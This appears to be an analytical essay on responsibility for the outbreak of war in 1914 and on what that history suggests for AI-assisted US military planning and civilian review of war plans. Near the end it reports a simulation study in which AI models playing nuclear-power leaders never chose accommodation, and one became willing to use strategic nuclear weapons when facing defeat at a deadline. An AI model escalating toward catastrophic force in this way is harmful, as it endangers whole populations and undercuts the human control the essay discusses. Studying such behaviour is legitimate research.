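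Herwig (2011), in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, also looks at every capital but is less forgiving than Clark. He argues that small groups of men in each one deliberately chose war for reasons of state, knowing the dangers, and that no government was forced into war by its own military machine.

William Mulligan made the most useful point for judging Fischer, which is that even if Berlin had been plotting a continental war, the plan could succeed only if Russia and France took up the challenge. If Russia had abandoned Serbia, German leaders would have had no justification for a preventive war. A complete explanation therefore has to include the decisions made in St Petersburg and Paris.

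However, the German plan looks more unusual when compared with the other powers' mobilisation plans. Mulligan notes that those plans were meant to concentrate troops and did not necessarily involve invading a neighbour. He cites the French order to keep troops back from the border as a clear case of political control over an army. A historian can spread responsibility for the crisis across six capitals, as Clark does, and still hold Germans alone responsible for a mobilisation plan that began with an attack on a neutral country.

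### Did belief in the offensive cause the war?

Political scientists approached 1914 by asking what a general theory would predict and then looking for it in the crisis. This method is risky because, as the historian Paul Kennedy warns in a passage quoted in Levy and Vasquez's *The Outbreak of the First World War*, the war offers enough data to suit any hypothesis a strategist already holds.

Van Evera argued that a "cult of the offensive" was a main cause of the war. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence stronger, but soldiers and civilians all over Europe believed that the attacker had the advantage. His theory predicts five things about states that hold this belief:

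- They follow more aggressive foreign policies, because conquest looks easy and security scarce.
- They see a large gain in mobilising or striking first.
- They are tempted into preventive war, since even a small shift in the balance of forces seems deadly.
- They confront rivals with accomplished facts instead of bargaining.
- They hide their plans more carefully.

The third prediction fits Germany best. On 18 July 1914 Jagow, the foreign secretary, wrote to one of his ambassadors that Russia would be ready to crush Germany in a few years. He said he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shirk a conflict if one arose. He was repeating the General Staff's argument. The fourth prediction also holds, because the Germans wanted Austria-Hungary to defeat Serbia before anyone could intervene.

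The prediction about secrecy matters most for relations between soldiers and civilians. Van Evera writes that planners hid the planned surprise attack on Liège from the chancellor, Tirpitz and possibly the Kaiser. A plan that relied less on surprise would have been easier to share with the people conducting diplomacy around it.

The evidence that the powers raced to move first is mixed. Russia and France began preparations in secret, but Germany held back its mobilisation until Russia had ordered its own, and France let Germany take the blame for the final ultimatums. Van Evera calculates that a state could gain only about two to four days by moving first, because its rivals usually noticed within hours. He concludes that the war was pre-emptive only "in some modest measure".

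Moltke is a problem for Van Evera's theory of a "cult of the offensive". Van Evera quotes him as saying that the offensive was the best defence, and a German observer as saying that the General Staff expected to beat France within four weeks. But in private Moltke had predicted a long and exhausting struggle, and historians now doubt that army leaders believed in a short war. He attacked because he thought Germany would lose if it waited. The theory can partly explain this, since a general who expects his own defences to fail also believes in the power of attack, but Moltke's belief was much gloomier than the word "cult" suggests.

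Jack Snyder, writing in the same issue of *International Security*, argued that armies prefer offensive plans for reasons of their own. An offensive lets a general staff set the terms of the war, justifies a large budget, promises a decisive victory that brings prestige, and gives officers a reason to keep politicians out of operations. His theory predicts that offensive plans will be most extreme where civilians do not examine them.

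Germany fits this prediction well. Moltke the Elder had planned only limited attacks against the same two enemies, so geography did not make Schlieffen's plan necessary. France fits it less well. Its ministers forbade Joffre to enter Belgium first, because that could have lost France an ally, but they left the rest of the plan to him, including an all-out offensive in Lorraine.

### Sagan's reply about alliances

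Scott Sagan answered both men in *1914 Revisited* (1986). He argued that the powers needed offensive plans because they had promised to help their allies, and that their generals had not fallen for a cult of the offensive. If France had only defended its own border, Germany could have sent most of its army east and beaten Russia. If Russia had only defended itself, Germany could have crushed France. If Germany had stayed behind its fortresses, Russia could have turned its full strength on Austria-Hungary.

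Sagan's theory predicts that planners will attack even when they know defence is strong, and that allies will press each other to attack early. France and Russia pressed each other in this way in their military convention, and Moltke and Conrad did so in their letters.

The theory explains the direction of the German attack less well. Germany could have helped Austria-Hungary against Russia most directly by sending its main army east, but Moltke let the plan for doing that lapse. An alliance commitment explains why Germany could not stand on the defensive everywhere, but not why it chose to attack through Belgium.

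Sagan's argument also weakens one of Van Evera's boldest claims, that the war might never have spread beyond Eastern Europe if Germany had had a limited plan to fight only in the east. France would have had strong reasons to attack while the German army was fighting in Poland. But an eastern plan would have spared Belgium, at least at first, which could have changed Britain's response.

### What German leaders wanted

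Jack Levy shifted the question from military doctrine to leaders' preferences. In the collection by Goertz and Levy, he distinguishes four ways the crisis could have ended: a negotiated peace with large Serbian concessions, a local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, a continental war that brought in Germany, Russia and France, and a world war in which Britain also fought. Each school of historians attributes a different ranking of these outcomes to Germany's leaders. The "inadvertent war" school in the table holds that governments stumbled into a war they did not want.

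| Interpretation | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent war, first version | Negotiated peace | Local war | Continental war | World war |
| Inadvertent war, second version | Local war | Negotiated peace | Continental war | World war |
| Fischer | Continental war | Local war | Negotiated peace | World war |
| Levy | Local war | Continental war | Negotiated peace | World war |

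Levy notes that Jarausch and Van Evera share his ranking of the outcomes German leaders preferred, although they explain the war differently. All the rankings put world war last, so the panic in Berlin when Britain seemed likely to fight is no help in choosing between them. The chancellor's complaints about Austrian slowness are better evidence. He wanted Serbia defeated quickly, while Russia was still hesitating, which would be odd if he preferred a continental war to a local one. German leaders also differed in their preferences. Moltke's advice in May 1914 fits Fischer's ranking much better than the chancellor's conduct does.

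Levy argues that Germany's policy rested on one belief, that Britain would stay out at least until it was too late to save France. He calls this belief a necessary condition for the blank cheque. He bases this on the night of 29–30 July, when Bethmann Hollweg suddenly began pressing Vienna to accept a compromise.

Marc Trachtenberg thinks that news of Russia's partial mobilisation caused this reversal. Levy disagrees, citing the order of the telegrams. After the Russian news, the chancellor still described the mobilisation as "far from meaning war" and was still concerned with putting the blame on Russia. He dropped that concern and hinted that Germany might abandon its ally only after Lichnowsky reported Grey's warning. The change in wording favours Levy, although the two pieces of news came so close together that both may have mattered. Dale Copeland dismisses the whole effort as a charade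 to make Germany look peaceful.

Others doubt that the chancellor ever relied on British neutrality. In June 1914 he told Lerchenfeld that even if Britain avoided provocation, it would join Germany's enemies in a war. Otte concludes that he expected Britain to fight if Germany attacked France or Belgium. However, Jarausch reports that Wilhelm von Stumm, the Foreign Office's expert on Britain, said after the war that he had advised Bethmann Hollweg wrongly in 1914. Levy's narrower version of the claim avoids part of the difficulty, because a chancellor could expect Britain to fight eventually and still hope that it would come too late.

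German diplomacy depended on keeping Britain out for the first weeks, which the war plan made unrealistic. The General Staff planned to invade Belgium, the one move that would bring Britain in at once. Levy believes that most of the British cabinet opposed intervention until Germany threatened Belgium, and that without the invasion Britain would have been considerably less likely to enter the war early. He does not think that better crisis management would easily have saved the peace. In his judgement, the probability of war was already high when the archduke died, and he writes in his chapter's abstract that leaders had little room to manoeuvre.

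### Were the civilians surprised?

The idea that the war was inadvertent owes much of its popularity to Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962), which describes Europe being forced into war by military schedules. If this account is right, the record should show that civilian leaders did not know beforehand what mobilisation would set off, were shocked when they found out, and tried but failed to stop the process.

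In his 1990–91 article *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*, Trachtenberg argued that political leaders in Berlin and St Petersburg understood that general mobilisation would lead to war, and that they made the final decisions themselves.

He is largely right about Germany. Even if one distrusts Riezler's diary, the sealed demand to Belgium and the chancellor's telegram to Paris of 31 July show that the chancellor expected mobilisation to mean war. At most, the General Staff had hidden from him how soon the first attack would come.

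Scholars disagree more about Russia. Levy and colleagues include Mulligan's view that Russian planners saw general mobilisation as an escalation but not as war. In the same discussion Levy quotes General Sergei Dobrorolski, who ran the Russian mobilisation section and wrote afterwards that once the moment had been fixed "there is no going back". On the night of 31 July Sazonov asked the German ambassador whether the ultimatum meant war, which suggests that he still hoped for time to negotiate. He may have known that Germany would probably attack, but not that its army could not wait.

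The third expectation holds only for a few hours on 1 August, when the Kaiser tried to turn the army east. Even then he managed to keep a division out of Luxembourg, and earlier in the crisis the chancellor had put off the generals' demands for two days. So the civilians could delay the plan but had no alternative to it.

Levy's account of the last steps to war helps to separate civilian from military responsibility. Russia's general mobilisation led to Germany's because German politicians, after warnings from the General Staff, decided to respond. Germany's mobilisation then led to war because the plan, which soldiers had drawn up years earlier, required troops to cross a border. Levy argues that if the plan had not required this, the same German decision would have made war more likely but not inevitable.

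If the war needed both the plan and the politicians' gamble, historians still have to decide which mattered more. Goertz and Levy suggest that the rarer condition is the more important cause. When a smoker's house blows up, people blame the gas leak rather than the match, because he has lit thousands of matches without harm. The German plan is an important cause by this rule, because every power could mobilise but only Germany's mobilisation included an immediate invasion. Germany's promise to support Austria-Hungary on 5–6 July was also unusual. Germany had supported Austria-Hungary in earlier Balkan crises, but either Germany had eventually drawn back or the other side had given way. The plan had been in force throughout those crises without causing a war, which is the best reason for treating the civilians' decision of July 1914 as equally important.

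## AI-assisted war planning and civilian review

On 1 August 1914 Moltke told the Kaiser that a new deployment took a year to prepare. US military staffs now have AI tools that can draft several plans in minutes or hours. The tools could give a government choices that Germany's leaders lacked, but they could also produce many versions of a plan whose assumptions nobody outside the staff has examined. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, a former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, has also compared AI with 1914 but drew a different lesson. The other comparisons with 1914 below are this report's inferences, not claims by the people who built, tested or studied the tools.

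### Drafting and comparing plans

American officers call each plan a staff proposes to its commander a "course of action". The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, runs a programme called Thunderforge to speed up the writing and testing of such plans. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the military wanted software that could summarise large amounts of information, draft operations plans and orders, wargame courses of action automatically, and compare their advantages and risks.

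Scale AI, a Californian company, won the prototype contract. Its system also uses software from Anduril and Microsoft. Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, the headquarters for US operations in those regions, were to receive it first. Both commands plan whole campaigns, as Schlieffen and Moltke did, whereas most published tests of AI planning involve much smaller problems.

Scale AI advertises an eBook on the programme, titled *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, on a page that it sponsors. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary on the website Newsroom America, attributes the number to a "leading defense research organization", which reportedly found that planning teams finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. Mission analysis is the early step in which a staff works out what its orders require and what limits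 apply, before comparing courses of action. The figure therefore does not support the title's claim about planning as a whole. Neither page names the research organisation or gives the number of teams, and the test does not appear to be public, so the figure is still only the vendor's claim.

Other accounts make a gain in mission analysis plausible. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College that compared a traditional staff with one using AI agents. The agents saved effort and did well on written products, but still needed human oversight. Student planners described in War on the Rocks used their tool mostly in mission analysis and less in later steps. Officers from an Army brigade, writing for the Modern War Institute, found AI most useful for clerical work that needed little judgement. It extracted tasks and deadlines from a division's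 order, and the officers sent their battalions a complete warning order within an hour.

The Army Research Laboratory's COA-GPT is a more ambitious tool that generates and compares courses of action. Officers can instruct it by drawing on a shared map. The laboratory took it to the Army's largest experimental exercise, at Fort Irwin in California, in July 2026. The laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) states the aim of cutting planning time "from days or hours to seconds", but reports no results.

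### The Air Force's tests against human planners

The Air Force has published more detailed results from the third of its DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments, held in September 2025. Military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on hypothetical problems, such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting warship, as did tools from six companies. The personnel and the tools received the same briefing, with about 20 pages of documents.

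In an Air Force experiment, human planners took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 per cent of these were viable and tactically valid. The figure for the best AI tool was 97 per cent, and the AI tools were up to 90 per cent faster than the humans, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution. His team had deliberately put the humans under stress and outside their usual training. One of them was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reworked the briefing's spreadsheets and text so that its software could process them. Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only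 one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. The headline figures also compared the best of the six tools with the humans as a group.

The gap in speed was even larger in an earlier DASH experiment, where AI tools generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds and human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three (Breaking Defense, 2025). But not all the AI plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. A minister reading a summary would miss this kind of mistake, which a specialist might catch.

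In these tests, a plan counted as good if it could work tactically. An evaluator using that standard could have approved the Liège coup without asking how it would affect diplomacy.

### Planning in the 2026 Iran war

The US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. The boldest claims about AI in the war are mostly about choosing targets. In DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, says AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, but he gives no example from campaign planning. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report that AI turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations". The Post was describing a system that suggested and ranked targets, so this is weak evidence about how officers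 planned the campaign as a whole.

US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, has said more about planning. According to Vincent (2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*), it put data scientists in its operations centre, where they built about 33 apps in the first two weeks of the war. One app took about 15 seconds to summarise the previous day's movements for the commander, General Randall Reed, a task that had previously taken four or five people hours. In a June interview, Reed said that AI also let his staff give other commanders transport options "faster and sooner" (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI*).

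These descriptions come from the command itself, and there was no control group. They mostly concern how to move and supply forces rather than whether to fight, so they don't show that AI influenced the decision to start the war.

### Who sets the premises

People still choose the objectives that AI tools plan for. In November 2025, U.S. Space Command gathered more than 70 of its leaders to work on its campaign order for 2026. The command gave them five campaign objectives, and they selected the doctrine and other documents that the AI tools would use. Four teams then looked at the campaign from different angles. One treated Space Command as supporting other commands, for example, and another as receiving their support. Staff checked the results. U.S. Space Command's *USSPACECOM hosts first AI-enabled summit* (2025) quotes an official who called this process "AI generated, human curated".

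The teams produced many options, but all served the same five objectives. Schlieffen's memorandum has the same weakness, because every route he compared was a way of attacking France. An AI tool given his instructions could have found more routes, but its output would probably not have addressed whether Germany should attack France at all.

AI tools can also miss what their users miss. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a July 2025 exercise in which US Army strategists drafted policy for a crisis that began with a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the scenario nor the AI system mentioned Taiwan, and the strategists left it out of their proposals. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI is by design unable to make such leaps. One exercise with a model that is now well out of date cannot establish that, but it does show that adding an AI system to a group does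 not guarantee that anyone will question what the group has overlooked.

The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* argues that AI systems increasingly determine which data count and how options reach commanders. A commander may therefore choose freely among options that already reflect someone else's judgement of what is relevant. Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser, said in November 2026 that AI helps with research but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). If he is right, planners still rely mainly on human analysts to predict what the enemy will do, which is the most important premise of a war plan.

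Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, plans to use the same AI tools for both sides in wargames. He also warned that "Adversaries may think differently than we do" (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). An AI opponent built on American assumptions could give planners false confidence, much as the Kaiser's war games did when his side always won.

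### Who outside the staff reads the plan

Civilian officials in the United States have a formal role that Bethmann Hollweg lacked. US law requires the secretary of defense to issue written guidance for contingency plans, with the president's approval, and requires a civilian under secretary to help review them. This role helps only if the reviewers are willing to disagree with the plan. Bethmann Hollweg thought a layman could not judge military necessity, and a reviewer today might defer to the software as well as to the officers.

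Toni Erskine of the Australian National University led a project from 2022 to 2025 on how AI could affect decisions to go to war. Australia's defence department paid for it. Erskine, in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, sets out four dangers:

- AI may displace human judgement, which could weaken deterrence or cause unintended escalation.
- Leaders may accept computer outputs without question, a tendency known as automation bias, and lose their own expertise.
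- If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a decision to fight may lose legitimacy at home and abroad.
- AI may change organisations and chains of command, for better or worse.

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, distinguish automated defences that could start a war by themselves from systems that advise human leaders. War planning tools are advisory systems. Erskine and Miller fear that leaders will mistake fluent output for reasoned judgement and hand over responsibility for their decisions. This is largely a forecast, but a July 2025 planning game described by Wilcox and Metcalf gives it some support. A team at the US Army War College asked an AI system for a plan and built on its answer. After thirty minutes the players realised that the plan ignored resource limits, but one of them still said, "The machine said it was okay."

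Schlieffen's memorandum also relied on divisions that did not exist, but he admitted in the text that his army was too small. Civilian reviewers of an AI-generated plan would need a similar statement of what it assumes and lacks. Contributors to the Australian project recommend ways to get one. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, wants contracts that let a defence ministry see a system's data, training and limitations. Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams want governments to document which tasks are assigned to people and which to the system. On 1 August 1914 nobody with the Kaiser could check Moltke's claim about the railways, and a minister without access to this information about an AI system would be just as dependent on the staff.

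The Pentagon is adopting AI faster than it is building the means to check it, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Its January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release. A presidential memorandum in June called for reliable and controllable systems but assigned no office or money to ensure this. The department also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

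AI can also carry information between diplomats and soldiers. During the Iran war, one of Transportation Command's apps searched State Department cables for news likely to affect the command's work, such as limits on bases or overflight, and summarised it for the command's political adviser. The app gave the military more information about diplomacy, but in 1914 the greater need was for diplomats to know more about the military plan, especially the date of the attack on Liège.

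### Cheap alternatives and shared assumptions

The comparison with 1914 fails most clearly on the work needed to maintain a second plan. Keeping the eastern deployment plan current took scarce staff labour every year, whereas a staff with AI can draft and revise an alternative with little work. This could matter a great deal in the United States, where Tadross and Jonker, two advocates of military AI quoted in The Washington Times (2026), say that staffs need two years to produce an operational plan that is often out of date before anyone can use it.

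Scale AI's *Securing America’s Decision Advantage* promises a "planning multiverse", in which AI agents would run thousands of simulations overnight to test assumptions and courses of action. This is a plan for what the company will design, not a report of what Thunderforge has done. The simulations could expose a weak assumption about roads or fuel, but they are less likely to expose one that the designers have built into every run, such as Moltke's certainty that France would fight.

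A written alternative also needs forces and supplies to carry it out. In DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026), Reed says Transportation Command never plans around "a single point of success". During the Iran war it could reroute aircraft because it had other airfields and had stored fuel in several places. Software could have given Moltke a new eastern timetable, but it could not have provided the depots in East Prussia needed to feed four more armies.

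Making plans easier to draft also does not help if officers want civilians to have only one choice. Waldersee wrote that when the General Staff dropped the eastern deployment, it hoped to stop politicians from interfering. A staff with that motive could withhold its alternatives from civilians.

Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan, raises another objection in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* (Denzel, 2026). He and his colleagues used language models to plan the command's future. The models produced several coherent accounts of its role, but each favoured one of the command's jobs and neglected the others. The planners used these failures to identify what the commander had to decide, and recommended that he accept three separate roles instead of forcing them into one scheme.

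Denzel therefore thinks that easily produced alternatives are useful if the staff shows where each one fails. He warns against treating AI as a "planning optimizer", because a balanced and complete-looking plan lets a staff avoid saying which goal matters most and which risks it will accept. He has seen staffs treat coherent AI recommendations as a substitute for a decision.

The German plan had nearly the opposite fault. It gave up almost everything else, including Belgian neutrality and time for diplomacy, for a quick defeat of France. Denzel's remedy would still have been useful, because it would have obliged Moltke to tell the chancellor in 1912 what the plan sacrificed. Bethmann Hollweg could then have compared it with a plan that accepted a slower war to keep Britain out, though he might not have chosen the slower war.

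### Does faster planning shorten political deliberation?

In 1914 slow planning left the Kaiser without an alternative on 1 August, and the surprise attack on Liège left almost no time for talks after mobilisation. Faster planning would have eased only the first problem. With modern software, the railway section might have told the Kaiser that evening how many corps could go east and what risk this created in the west. A government today could delay a commitment longer if it knew its staff could adapt a plan quickly.

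Armies want speed mainly to act before the enemy does. *Media Monitor* reports that, under the US Joint Warfighting Concept, the side that thinks and decides faster is expected to win. *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, suggests that AI could let the military reconsider its 72-hour cycle for planning daily air operations. Faster planning is a practical improvement once a war has begun, but before a war, officers who can plan in an hour may press ministers to decide in an hour, especially if they think the enemy is doing the same.

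Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how AI models behave under deadlines. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but no model chose accommodation or withdrawal. Against the other models, Claude won every game without a deadline and a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75 per cent with one. One model that had seemed passive became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline.

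Newer models have replaced all three, and Payne's models played national leaders rather than advising them. The results still give good reason to test planning tools with and without time limits, because a system that gives cautious advice in a slow exercise may not do so in a crisis.

Some researchers in the Australian project think AI could also help slow a crisis. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that it might help leaders see when an opponent is acting out of fear, and recognise their own part in causing that fear. Moltke could have benefited from such advice on 29 July 1914, when he took Russia's preparations for a clever scheme. But Wheeler and Holmes base their argument on theory and thought experiments, and they warn that relying too much on AI could weaken the personal contact that diplomacy depends on.

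Admiral Richard Correll, who leads US Strategic Command, told DefenseScoop that the command will keep a "human-in-the-loop" for decisions about nuclear weapons. This protects against a machine starting a war by itself. It would not have solved Germany's problem, because people made every decision in July 1914 but had only one war plan.

Groen worries more about militaries adopting AI too slowly than too quickly. When he was director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, he told a Washington audience that his worries began with 1914. Breaking Defense reported that he described cavalry with lances charging machine guns because commanders who used modern technology every day had not understood how it would change war. He expects something similar to happen to staffs that still plan with slides and manual processes if their enemy plans with AI.

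Groen was talking about the battlefields of 1914, not the July Crisis, so his lesson is partly compatible with civilian review. An army can adopt AI quickly while ministers take their time reviewing its plans in peacetime. In a crisis the two aims conflict, because the enemy can use every hour spent on review. Moltke made this argument to Bethmann Hollweg about the days Germany was losing to Russia. Groen's comparison also fits the German General Staff poorly. The Staff had mastered the railways, the most important military technology in its planning, and the precision of its timetables was one reason the plan was so hard to change.
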